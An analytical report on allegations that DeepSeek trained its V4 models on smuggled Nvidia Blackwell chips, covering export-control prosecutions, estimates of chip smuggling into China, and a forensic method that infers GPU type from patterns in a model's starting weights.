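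Nvidia declined to comment when Reuters published the US official's account on 23 February 2026, according to the Reuters text in Arab News. It declined again two days later, when Reuters asked about DeepSeek's decision to withhold V4 from US chipmakers, according to Virginia Business. Nvidia did not repeat its "far-fetched" comment in February, but its H200 shipments to China were stalled over the government's conditions at the time, which gave it a good reason not to contradict an administration official in public.

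### The case for doubt

The seven sources for the December and February accounts are all anonymous, and none is known to have produced a document. Doubters can also cite Nvidia's long-standing argument that smuggled systems are a poor purchase because it services and supports only products sold through authorised channels. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, and a single failure can interrupt it. If DeepSeek bought servers that smugglers had taken apart and reassembled, it would be relying on machines that Nvidia would not repair to train its most important model.

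DeepSeek is better placed than most buyers to manage without that help. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on V4, describes replacing cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, with the company's own software. It also describes a system that lets the model resume generating text after a fatal hardware error. DeepSeek would still need spare parts, but other Chinese buyers have the same problem, and there is still an open market for such servers.

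A better objection is that DeepSeek may have used Blackwells lawfully in another country. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, said Nvidia GPUs could sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The same article reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

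The November 2026 study by Unemployment Labs does not refute this objection either, because it matched V4's weights to Blackwell hardware but could not establish where the chips were. The main evidence that they were in China is statements from The Information's six sources and the US official.

### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pressed Washington to allow more chip sales to China. Trump approved H200 sales two days before The Information published its story, and proof of large-scale smuggling would have helped opponents of that decision.

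In January 2026 a US lawmaker said Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that China's military later used. Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare", according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. In April, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek launched on Huawei's chips first, as quoted in Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*.

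The first buyer also pays Nvidia for a server wherever it ends up, so diversion doesn't reduce Nvidia's immediate revenue. A strict investigation could drive customers away. But smuggling scandals can lead to tighter rules and legal trouble, so Nvidia has reasons to prevent them too.

The allegation against DeepSeek helps the case of officials who favour tighter controls and fear that China will divert commercial chips to its military. But Nvidia's own stake in the matter is at least as important, because its 2025 statement depended on how thoroughly it had investigated.

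### Huang's admission in December 2026

A year after the "far-fetched" statement, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Huang acknowledged smuggling into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. This was his first such acknowledgment, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

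The two statements are compatible if read literally, since Huang could believe that smuggling happens and still doubt that anyone builds phantom data centres for it. But Nvidia can no longer suggest that smuggling is implausible. Huang's admission was general, so it adds little to the evidence about DeepSeek.

Two days before the Senate hearing, House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. By the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

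His defence is that Nvidia did not know. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. Members of both parties want to know whether the government contacted Nvidia about Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Commerce put on the Entity List in November. If officials had warned Nvidia about diversion before December 2025, its remark about pursuing every tip would deserve much closer scrutiny.

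### DeepSeek's reported denial

According to PhoneArena, the only outlet to report the denial, DeepSeek claimed to be training its next model on Nvidia H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips instead of Blackwells. The article did not quote DeepSeek or name a spokesperson.

DeepSeek did not respond to The Information in December, or to Reuters on 23 February about the official's account and two days later about its withholding of V4. When V4 came out in April, Reuters wrote, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), that DeepSeek had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but "has not commented" on whether they were subject to export bans. Reuters would probably not have written that if DeepSeek had publicly denied using Blackwells four months earlier. No first-hand statement supports the denial, so it should carry very little weight.

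The denial's account of the hardware is only partly plausible. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, and a large enough cluster of them could have trained V4 too, though more slowly than Blackwells. The Ascend 910C is harder to believe as a main training chip. In August 2025, news reports said that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascend chips for its planned R2 model, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the problems included unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and used the Ascends for inference (running a finished model).

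The Chinese government did not deny the allegation either. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters in February that Beijing opposes "expansive use of export controls" and the politicisation of trade and technology. Embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu had said much the same in January about Nvidia's alleged help to DeepSeek. Neither reply addressed which chips DeepSeek had.

### What DeepSeek disclosed with V4

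DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 without saying whether it had trained the model on Nvidia chips, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. For V3, it had disclosed the type of chip, the number of chips and the GPU-hours. The pre-training section of the V4 report gives none of these, though it does give the amount of training text (32 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro), the batch sizes and the learning rates.

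This silence fits the official's claim that DeepSeek wanted to hide its use of Blackwells. DeepSeek could also have stayed silent to protect a supplier that had lawfully rented it the chips, or to avoid advertising its reliance on Nvidia while Beijing was promoting Chinese chips.

DeepSeek mentioned both chipmakers in one passage, about a technique for running "mixture-of-experts" models. Each layer of V4-Pro contains 384 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to six of them. The experts are spread over many chips, which must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek's technique divides the experts into small groups so that the chips can compute with one group while transferring data for the next.

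DeepSeek said it had validated this technique on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. It reported that general inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong existing methods. Some time-sensitive work, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning, ran up to 1.96 times as fast, according to DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own output. DeepSeek gave no such measurements for pre-training, so the passage is poor evidence of which chips it used for that stage.

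Other passages point more clearly to Nvidia:

- DeepSeek built V4's training framework on the one it had developed for V3, which it trained on H800s.
- It replaced cuBLAS "end-to-end" so that pre-training, later training and inference would give identical results. Since cuBLAS runs only on Nvidia chips, this implies that DeepSeek was developing V4 on them.
- It published the code for its mixture-of-experts technique in a version for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.
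- It described running part of the later training on "our GPU cluster", although it called Huawei's chips NPUs elsewhere in the report.

Together these passages make it very likely that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for at least part of V4's training, but they are consistent with either Hopper or Blackwell chips. V4's use of 4-bit numbers doesn't settle which. Blackwell can do 4-bit arithmetic directly and Hopper cannot, but DeepSeek introduced the format only after pre-training, and it converted the 4-bit weights to 8-bit for the training calculations, which Hopper can handle.

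DeepSeek also said that "constraints in high-end compute capacity" were why it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. It expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were in use at scale in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek was describing a shortage of chips for serving customers, and a company can have enough chips to train a model but too few to offer it cheaply to millions of people.

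### Huawei's part in V4

Hours after the release, Huawei said that V4 could run on its Ascend 950 clusters and that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training. Baptista's report does not specify which part, so it could have been a substantial share of pre-training or a short stage at the end. Huawei made no such claim about V4-Pro, the larger model. Huawei had a commercial reason to advertise its role, but the claim is modest enough to be believable, and DeepSeek could still have used Nvidia chips for the rest of the training.

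Some outlets exaggerated this. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself "said it used" Ascend processors to train the model, although Baptista attributed the training claim to Huawei and limited it to part of V4-Flash. LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4* described the family as "trained entirely" on Huawei's Ascend 950PR, with no dependence on Nvidia or CUDA. DeepSeek's technical report contradicts this, since it describes CUDA software and tests on Nvidia GPUs. The timing also makes LabIndex's claim doubtful, because Huawei had scheduled the 950PR for early 2026, only months before DeepSeek released V4.

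The error most likely comes from confusing training a model with running it, which is called inference. Much of the launch coverage was about V4 running on Chinese chips. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*, for example, called the release a "symbolic break from Nvidia reliance", but described the work on Huawei's platform as "inference adaptation". TrendForce also described Huawei's support as mainly for inference, along with tools for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Nvidia likewise promotes running V4 on its Blackwell and Hopper chips. Anyone can download V4's weights and adapt them to another chip, whatever hardware DeepSeek used to produce them.

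A group that included Huawei later said it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, updating every weight in the model. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after pre-training and usually takes much less computation. The group started from the model DeepSeek had already released, so its work is not evidence of how DeepSeek made V4. Tom's Hardware reported that the group published no benchmarks and did not say how long the run took.

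The US official had predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips for the training. At the launch, Huawei made that claim itself, while DeepSeek credited neither Huawei nor Nvidia.

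## How the chips are said to have reached China

The only public account of how DeepSeek got its Blackwells comes from The Information's six sources, because the US official would not discuss the route. The free opening of The Information's article contains only an outline, and other outlets' summaries add details.

### The alleged route

1. Shell companies bought enough Nvidia servers to fill a data centre somewhere in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. PhoneArena called the buyers "phantom data centers".
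2. The buyers set up the site to full specification, Tom's Hardware reported. The Decoder wrote instead that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the hardware.
3. Nvidia's server partners, the companies that build machines around its boards, sent contractors to inspect the site. Tom's Hardware reported that they confirmed both the installation and its compliance with export rules. Bloomberg Law also mentioned an inspection by server companies.
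4. Dealers then took the servers apart, according to The Decoder.
5. The dealers moved the hardware through customs "under false pretenses", The Decoder wrote. PhoneArena described the parts as disguised as other items, and Tom's Hardware said they travelled in suitcases.
6. The dealers put the systems back together at Chinese facilities, again according to The Decoder.

The outlets disagree about who set up the servers, which affects how much Nvidia could have known. If Nvidia's own staff installed them, the company would have a record of the site and could go back to check. If a server maker's contractors installed them, Nvidia may have known little beyond the buyer's name.

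The claim that the chips travelled in suitcases is hard to take literally. A complete eight-GPU server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so a traveller could carry the GPUs or circuit boards but not the whole machine. The 2,000 to 2,300 GPUs PhoneArena reported would fill at least 250 such servers, and the smugglers would probably have needed ordinary freight for most of the weight.

Smugglers reportedly preferred eight-GPU servers because they are smaller than rack-scale systems. A GB300 NVL72 cabinet stands about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Decoder adds that the eight-GPU servers are easier to maintain, which is important to a buyer who cannot call Nvidia for repairs.

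Smugglers could have a reason to build a real data centre and then take it apart, because a large order can attract an inspection. Epoch AI cites press reports about a broker called William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to visit the site. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted and resold in China. Nvidia's staff wanted to ensure that the costly equipment was properly installed, so a smuggler could pass the inspection with a working site and move the servers afterwards.

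### Operation Gatekeeper

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that four federal cases since 2025 involve shell companies and false paperwork. The Justice Department announced one of them, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025, two days before The Information's story. The Wire China described Gatekeeper as a US-based operation that had smuggled Nvidia's chips to China. PhoneArena put the value at more than $160 million and identified the chips as H100s and H200s.

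The case has produced at least one plea deal. Epoch AI's list of cases includes 1,776 H100s from Hao Global, a company in the Gatekeeper case. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal treats these chips as having reached China. They would be worth about $44 million at $25,000 each, the price implied by other H100 entries in the list, so the deal seems to cover only part of the $160 million.

Gatekeeper involved Hopper chips and a network in the US. It makes the claim about false customs descriptions more believable, but it is not evidence for the claim about phantom data centres in Southeast Asia.

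### The Supermicro charges

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. In April it said most of the allegations it had compiled, from this and other cases, were still unproven in court.

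Prosecutors allege that the defendants used a front company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order the servers. They say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many machines, and that most went on to China through a network of brokers. The first and last stages of this route resemble those in the DeepSeek story.

A manufacturer's inspection also gives little protection if its own staff are helping the smugglers. According to the DeepSeek report, server makers sent the contractors who approved the sites. In the Supermicro case, people at a server maker are accused of directing the diversion themselves.

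The indictment explicitly links only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers to China, all from April and May 2025, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total went there. At the same average price per chip, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, roughly seven times PhoneArena's upper figure. The alleged diversion of B200s began in April 2025, early enough to supply a cluster that DeepSeek was using that December.

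### Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2023. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling largely because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI calculates the gap as 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s. The missing chips could be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

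US officials opened an inquiry in 2024, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly bought from Aivres, a US server maker, as well as directly from Nvidia, so a ban on Nvidia's own sales would not necessarily have stopped its supply.

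Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would block AI chip sales at all, because it left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made products. BIS rejected that reading.

### Blackwells traced to China

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which has ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times carried the report. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The other, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

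Shuoyao's loan documents gave the rack's serial number. Stan says Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. *The Trail of Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Gigabyte later said it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 but would not name the customer.

This is strong evidence because the borrower had no obvious reason to incriminate itself and the manufacturer recognised the serial number. It isn't proof, because a borrower can list collateral that is somewhere else. If the rack is in Shanghai, that weakens Jensen Huang's earlier claim that such systems are too big to smuggle, and the reported preference for eight-GPU servers would be for convenience. Nobody has explained how the rack would have got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

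Other findings involve smaller quantities. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. Lava could not establish where the chips physically were. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, often as part of larger contracts.

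#### The Indonesian racks

A Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025 may help explain PhoneArena's figure. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China*. The chips ended up "in the hands of" a Chinese AI company, which could mean the company rented them remotely.

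The top of PhoneArena's range is also 2,300, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A writer could have arrived at "2,000 to 2,300" by mixing up those two numbers with The Information's story. This is a guess, but it accounts for both ends of the range, which the V3 figure alone does not. It does not explain why PhoneArena specified B200s and B100s, because the Indonesian chips were in GB200 racks.

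### Whether any case leads to DeepSeek

US authorities have not publicly named DeepSeek as a recipient in the Gatekeeper, Supermicro or Megaspeed cases. The cases make the allegation against DeepSeek more plausible by showing that smugglers divert chips in large numbers, but they do not show that any of those chips went to DeepSeek.

The March 2026 letters from members of Congress to Lutnick did not tie DeepSeek to any of these cases either. According to Axios, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, named DeepSeek when he responded to the Supermicro charges but did not tie it to the servers in the case. He listed it with Alibaba and Tencent as companies looking for any chance to "lie, cheat or steal" to get US technology.

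The Chinese companies that appear in these cases do not include DeepSeek. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the six companies that Commerce listed with Megaspeed, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The Shanghai loan documents name Shuoyao and Kezhan.

The closest known link is Alice Huang. The Information's *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* reported in November 2026, citing three people with direct knowledge, that companies tied to her had recently invested in DeepSeek. According to the headline, the companies promised DeepSeek Nvidia chips, which suggests that DeepSeek still wanted such chips and had a possible supplier. But the promise doesn't show that any chips were delivered, and an investment described as recent in November 2026 is poor evidence of where DeepSeek got chips it was allegedly using a year earlier.

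### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate for the actual number of chips is about 466,000. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left the legitimate supply chain, a total compiled from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

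The second method starts with the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. For both methods, it ran the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input to produce a range instead of a single total.

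| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smugglers of AI servers may be much easier or harder to catch than tax evaders. Several cases also appear in both methods, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

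Earlier estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's method, so the three estimates are not independent.

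Even the low end of the estimate is well above the number of chips DeepSeek is said to have used. The 2,000 to 2,300 chips reported by PhoneArena would be about 5,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the median estimate. Blackwells were also on sale in China well before December 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into the country between April and July 2025, and that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available model. Epoch AI's breakdown of those sales implies about 13,000 B200s.

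That market makes it more plausible that DeepSeek had Blackwells, but it does little to support the phantom data centre story. DeepSeek could have bought servers from Chinese dealers without knowing how they had entered the country. One dealer told The New York Times in 2024 about a single order for 2,000 chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after the discovery. That is defensible on a world scale, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But the same chips would make up roughly a third of the computing power in China, which is the share that matters for export controls.

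### Location checks

A location check estimates where a chip is by timing its reply to a message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds cannot be more than about 600 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion also causes delays. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot reply in its place.

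In December 2025 Nvidia was developing optional software of this kind for Blackwell and later chips, according to Reuters reporting that The Decoder cited. A smuggler would choose not to install it, so it would mainly help honest data centre owners keep track of their own machines.

Congress has considered making such checks compulsory. In late November 2026, ChinaTechNews reported that the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, supported by OpenAI and other leading AI developers, were on course to be included in the year-end defence legislation. None of the bills had yet become law.

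Phantom data centres allegedly exploit the fact that inspectors visit only once, which lets smugglers move the servers afterwards. Regular location checks would expose a server that responded from Malaysia one month and from northern China the next. Smugglers could keep the servers offline, so the rules would also have to require owners to explain any chip that stopped responding.

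## What the published V4 models reveal about their hardware

DeepSeek did not say which chips it had used to pre-train V4, and such omissions are common. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analysed. But DeepSeek did publish V4's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine the model's output. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported that the weights of both V4 models contain traces of Blackwell chips. Until then, the public case against DeepSeek had relied on anonymous sources and an official's statement, without technical evidence.

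### How a chip leaves a pattern in the weights

Before training starts, developers usually set a model's weights to pseudo-random numbers. These look random, but an algorithm calculates them from a single number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, uses an algorithm called Philox by default to generate these numbers on a GPU, according to *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026).

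A GPU divides this work among its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes as the closest GPU equivalent to an ordinary processor's cores. Each SM runs many parallel workers called threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) says that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM for a large block of weights. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed, and the threads take turns filling the weights in order. A chip with more SMs has more threads, so the same numbers end up in different places.

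Imagine one chip with three threads and another with four. Thread A's list begins A1, A2, A3, and threads B, C and D have lists of their own. Both chips use the same seed, so thread A has the same list on each. They fill twelve weights like this:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
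| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

Nine of the numbers appear in both rows, but only the first three are in the same place. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate both rows and check which one matches a real model.

Real chips have far more threads:

| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
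| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

By the same reasoning as in the small example, only the first 270,336 numbers in a block would be the same on an H800 and a B200 with the same seed. That is about 0.05% of a block of 500 million weights.

The GB200 has more SMs than the B200, although both are Blackwells, because Nvidia sells its chips with some SMs switched off. The full Blackwell Ultra design has 160 SMs, according to Nvidia, so a B300 has 12 switched off and a GB300 has eight. The SM count therefore identifies only a group of products, and cannot distinguish a B200 from a B300, or an H800 from an H100 SXM.

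### Recovering the seed and the thread count

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some almost unchanged. A language model's vocabulary often includes entries for symbols that never occur in its training text, and the weights for those entries barely change. The other weights keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. *Sign Lock-In* (2026), a paper on compressing models, independently found that weights tend to keep the plus or minus sign they were randomly given at the start.

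DePue knew neither V4's seed nor its thread count, so he searched for the pair that best reproduced the surviving traces. Across all the models, he tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. He then tested the best combination on weights he had kept out of the search. A search that large will always produce some matches by chance, but those should fail on the weights he kept out.

The search can succeed only if the developer's seed is among those tried. Many developers choose simple seeds. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, for example, used 0 and a few multiples of 8 in its experiments. But PyTorch accepts about 18 quintillion seeds, so a search of 6 trillion would almost certainly miss one picked at random from the whole range. For that reason alone, the method probably can't work on every model.

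DePue expressed the strength of each match in sigma, a measure of how far a result stands above random variation. A faint trace can give a very high sigma if it extends over enough weights. If someone compares a million weights with a million unrelated numbers, the correlation will typically be within about 0.001 of zero, and that distance is one sigma. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore be 50 sigma, even though it would look negligible on a chart.

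With 6 trillion attempts, Unemployment Labs expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. That threshold is slightly cautious, since the standard formula for normally distributed noise gives a little over 7. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the study reached 20. Luck is not a serious explanation for results this high, but they could still reflect a mistake about what the pattern means, so the checks on known hardware are at least as important.

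### What the weights matched

V4-Flash, the smaller model, matched chips with 148 SMs, which means B200s or B300s. V4-Pro matched chips with 152 SMs, which means GB200s or GB300s. DeepSeek V3, which the company trained on H800s, correctly matched Hopper.

The other four Blackwell matches were models from three more Chinese developers. MiniMax-M3 matched the 148-SM chips. Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro matched the 152-SM chips. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training, so the six matches may come from only five separate training runs.

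The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper rather than Blackwell. He found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips called ASICs. The timing is also plausible, because each of the four companies with a Blackwell match had released an earlier model that matched Hopper.

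### How well the method has been checked

For 24 of the models DePue examined, the developer had publicly named the hardware, and the method's result matched every time. The sample is small enough that a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. Matches on Blackwell models are also stronger evidence than matches on Hopper models, since a method that always returned "Hopper" would get every Hopper model right. The most useful example is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia named the GB200 for one phase of its training, and the method found 152 SMs.

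DePue also ran PyTorch on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched bit for bit, according to the Russian news report *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026). An H100 could not reproduce them. This is the best single piece of evidence about DeepSeek's hardware, because it doesn't depend on statistics about faint traces.

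DePue confirmed only one other model on a physical Blackwell GPU, Kimi K3. A GB200 reproduced all 13 of K3's surviving rows. V4-Pro has the same 152-SM layout as K3, so that test gives the V4-Pro result some indirect support, but the evidence for V4-Pro is still weaker than for V4-Flash.

#### The AMD alternative

DePue identified one other AI chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X, which also needs a US licence for export to China. It can be set to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and he confirmed that it then arranges the numbers in the same way.

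AMD and Nvidia chips give very slightly different results for one of the calculations involved, which makes it possible to tell the two makers apart. The results differ for 377 values in V4-Flash. Owen reports that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases, AMD's in none, and neither in the remaining 14.

Other research supports the idea behind this test. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* reports that repeating a calculation on the same setup gave bit-for-bit identical results, while different hardware introduced small numerical differences.

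The AMD test was inconclusive for the other five models, including V4-Pro. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. That argument is convincing, but it relies on a developer's likely motives rather than a measurement.

#### Replication and reception

DePue published his code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. Antipov wrote that, as of 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. But anyone with a suitable GPU can check them for errors, while nobody outside The Information or the US government can check the earlier allegations.

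The press mostly accepted the result. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence strong and the method "clever yet simple". PC Format's Polish-language *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) was more cautious, saying in a heading that the evidence was only circumstantial.

On X, DePue announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. In his report, he more carefully called the patterns "strongly suggestive" that Blackwells created the starting weights. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* went further than either, saying the patterns were consistent "only" with Blackwell chips, although it described the AMD alternative two paragraphs later.

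### Creating the weights and training them

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created a model's starting weights, but a developer can then train the model on other hardware. Generating the starting weights takes very little computing compared with training, so DeepSeek could in principle have generated them on a handful of Blackwells and trained the model on a cluster of H800s. The study's estimates of cluster size assume that this didn't happen.

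The assumption is reasonable because developers normally generate the starting weights at the beginning of the training job, on the machines that will run it. Moving the weights to a different type of chip would add work for no obvious benefit, especially if the second cluster was slower. DePue therefore says the fingerprint is evidence, but not proof, that Blackwells did the training.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code shows that parts of the same model can originate on different hardware. Most of its weights match Hopper, because Moonshot built it on an older model, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot apparently added that part later, on newer machines. A model's fingerprint therefore records where each part began and gives no direct information about the months of computing that followed.

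This is also consistent with Huawei's claim about V4-Flash, since DeepSeek could have started training the model on Blackwells and done some later training on Huawei's Ascends. Hugging Face found that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips alongside foreign ones.

The result is much harder to reconcile with the denial that PhoneArena attributed to DeepSeek, which named H800s and Ascend 910Cs. An H800 has 132 SMs and would have left a Hopper pattern. If DeepSeek did issue the denial, it was at best incomplete, because the company or someone working for it used a Blackwell GPU to create at least V4-Flash's starting weights.

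DeepSeek probably did not plant or disguise the pattern. It released V4 more than six months before DePue published his method and had no reason to make its model look as if it came from a banned chip. Future models will be less informative because a developer who has read the study can generate the starting weights on an ordinary processor or overwrite the unused vocabulary entries before release.

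### Whether the chip types match the December report

The study strongly supports The Information's general claim that DeepSeek was using Blackwells to develop its next major model, but the article's details fit the study's findings less well.

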